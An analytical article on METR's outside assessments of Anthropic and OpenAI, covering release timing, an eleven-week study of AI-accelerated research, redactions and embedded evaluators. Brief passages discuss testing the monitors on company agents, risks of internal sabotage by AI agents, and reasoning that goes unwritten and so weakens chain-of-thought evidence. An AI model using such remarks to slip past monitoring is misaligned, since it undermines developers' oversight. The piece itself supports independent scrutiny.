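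In METR's later work at Anthropic, at least three months passed between the end of one model's training and METR's publication of its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October respectively.

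Staff were using such models heavily. Those with Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge their own productivity. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median answer was that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, and METR gave reasons to doubt even that. But the argument for assessing internal use depends only on staff using the models heavily, so it holds even if the factor of 12 is wrong.

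METR's other argument is that some questions take longer to answer than a launch allows. One METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the systems that monitor its agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Each company uses its monitoring systems on many models in turn, so there is no reason to study them only in the week before a release. Neither exercise would have fit into a week, the usual length of a test for a Claude model.

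### What a check before release can still do

Testing on a fixed schedule may come too late to inform a developer's decision to delay a launch, strengthen a safeguard or restrict who gets the model. Suppose METR opened a one-month window every six months and published two months after each one closed, as it did in the pilot. If a company finished a model the day after a window closed, the model would wait five months for the next window, and the public would wait another three for the report. Newsroom America notes that in METR's original plot the time horizon doubled every four months. At that rate, the best models' time horizon would quadruple over those eight months.

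The actual gap was similar, at almost five months. The pilot's window closed on 16 March, and METR's next exercise began on 12 August. In between, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could report on Sol only because it also tested that model before launch.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report, is another example of the delay. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low as of 15 July, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date its judgement applied to. Anthropic may have heard METR's view earlier, since the two were working together, but nobody outside the two organisations could have used it to question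 a release in between.

How much the delay matters depends on where the harm could start. If the worry is that customers will use a model to make a weapon, most of the risk begins at release. The relevant safeguards are the filters on the public product, and a tester who breaks them a week before launch gives the developer a chance to repair them. If the report came two months later, the public version would be vulnerable in the meantime. If the worry is sabotage by AI agents inside the company, the risk begins with internal use. The relevant safeguards are monitoring and limits on what agents can access, which the company can change at any time, so testing them before a launch has no special advantage.

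METR's claim is limited in the same way. It called periodic assessment "much more promising" for risks from misalignment, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, but did not say the same about misuse by customers. It also kept testing models before launch, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

A launch also forces the developer to make a decision on a known date. If METR gives a company a worrying assessment mid-quarter, the company may simply carry on. Scheduled assessments would have more force if companies agreed to delay steps such as giving agents wider permissions until they had responded to the assessor. METR's summary of the pilot mentions no such agreement.

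### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second exercise, METR studied only Anthropic, estimating how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) puts the team at four researchers, which fits if some of them worked part-time. Two and a half full-time people over the period's 57 weekdays comes to about 140 person-days. That is far more time than any outside tester had with a Claude model before launch, although the METR team was studying a company, not tuning a scaffold.

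The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. As usual, METR accepted free tokens but no payment, and it used the tokens mostly for data analysis.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. It estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

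The public can check little of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument has some force, because if faster research is itself dangerous, so is publishing a technique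 that doubles its pace. But the same argument lets a company withhold more evidence as its progress becomes more worrying.

Six weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had argued for the opposite approach in a personal capacity. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify, so outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence. Cotra wanted them to publish as much of it as possible, so that competitors could copy good practices, outside scientists could join the debate, and everyone could judge the investigators' work. METR's report on Anthropic gave outsiders a careful conclusion but little of the material they would need to do these things.

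### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. McCandlish described the eleven-week assessment as separate from this arrangement, since work on it had begun well before Amodei's commitment.

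| | Pilot | Anthropic assessment | Embedded team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Four weeks | Eleven weeks | Continuing |
| METR staff | Not given in its summary | About 2.5 full-time | Six people |
| Access | Best internal models, raw chains of thought, company information | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, interviews | Similar to the company's risk staff |
| Company's control | Approves the release of its non-public information | Can redact any non-public information | Can require narrowly defined redactions |
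| METR's right to discuss redactions | Notes those it judges highly relevant | Can disclose whether its findings depended on them | Can question them publicly |

The limits on redaction matter most because Anthropic removed so much from the November report. Under the new terms, the company can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic is also setting up two lower tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need approval to publish. SecureBio is working under those terms. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, but Anthropic can make redactions, which they may dispute.

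Even METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The lack of access to architecture could matter, because METR relied partly on information about it in the pilot to find that the best models had to write down long chains of reasoning. If a later model could do such reasoning without writing it down, its written reasoning would be much weaker evidence. METR would at least need Anthropic to tell it that the design had changed.

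Reuters reported in the week of the announcement that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, though a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose limits on access.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access. Mother Jones found that the arrangement falls far short of the independence standards for bank examiners. METR refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and had raised about $71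 million in commitments in the six months to August, but it still needs Anthropic's permission for this access.

Anthropic also takes a risk by giving outsiders access. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and later probed its public infrastructure. METR believed the attackers had not accessed any sensitive information.

As far as the public accounts show, OpenAI had done less by then to carry out its promise. UA.News reported the commitment in October but gave no terms for access or publication. OpenAI had let METR investigate the July attack on Hugging Face and had hosted the three-week exercise with METR and Redwood. Both gave outsiders access to the company for a particular purpose, without the continuing presence that Altman had pledged.
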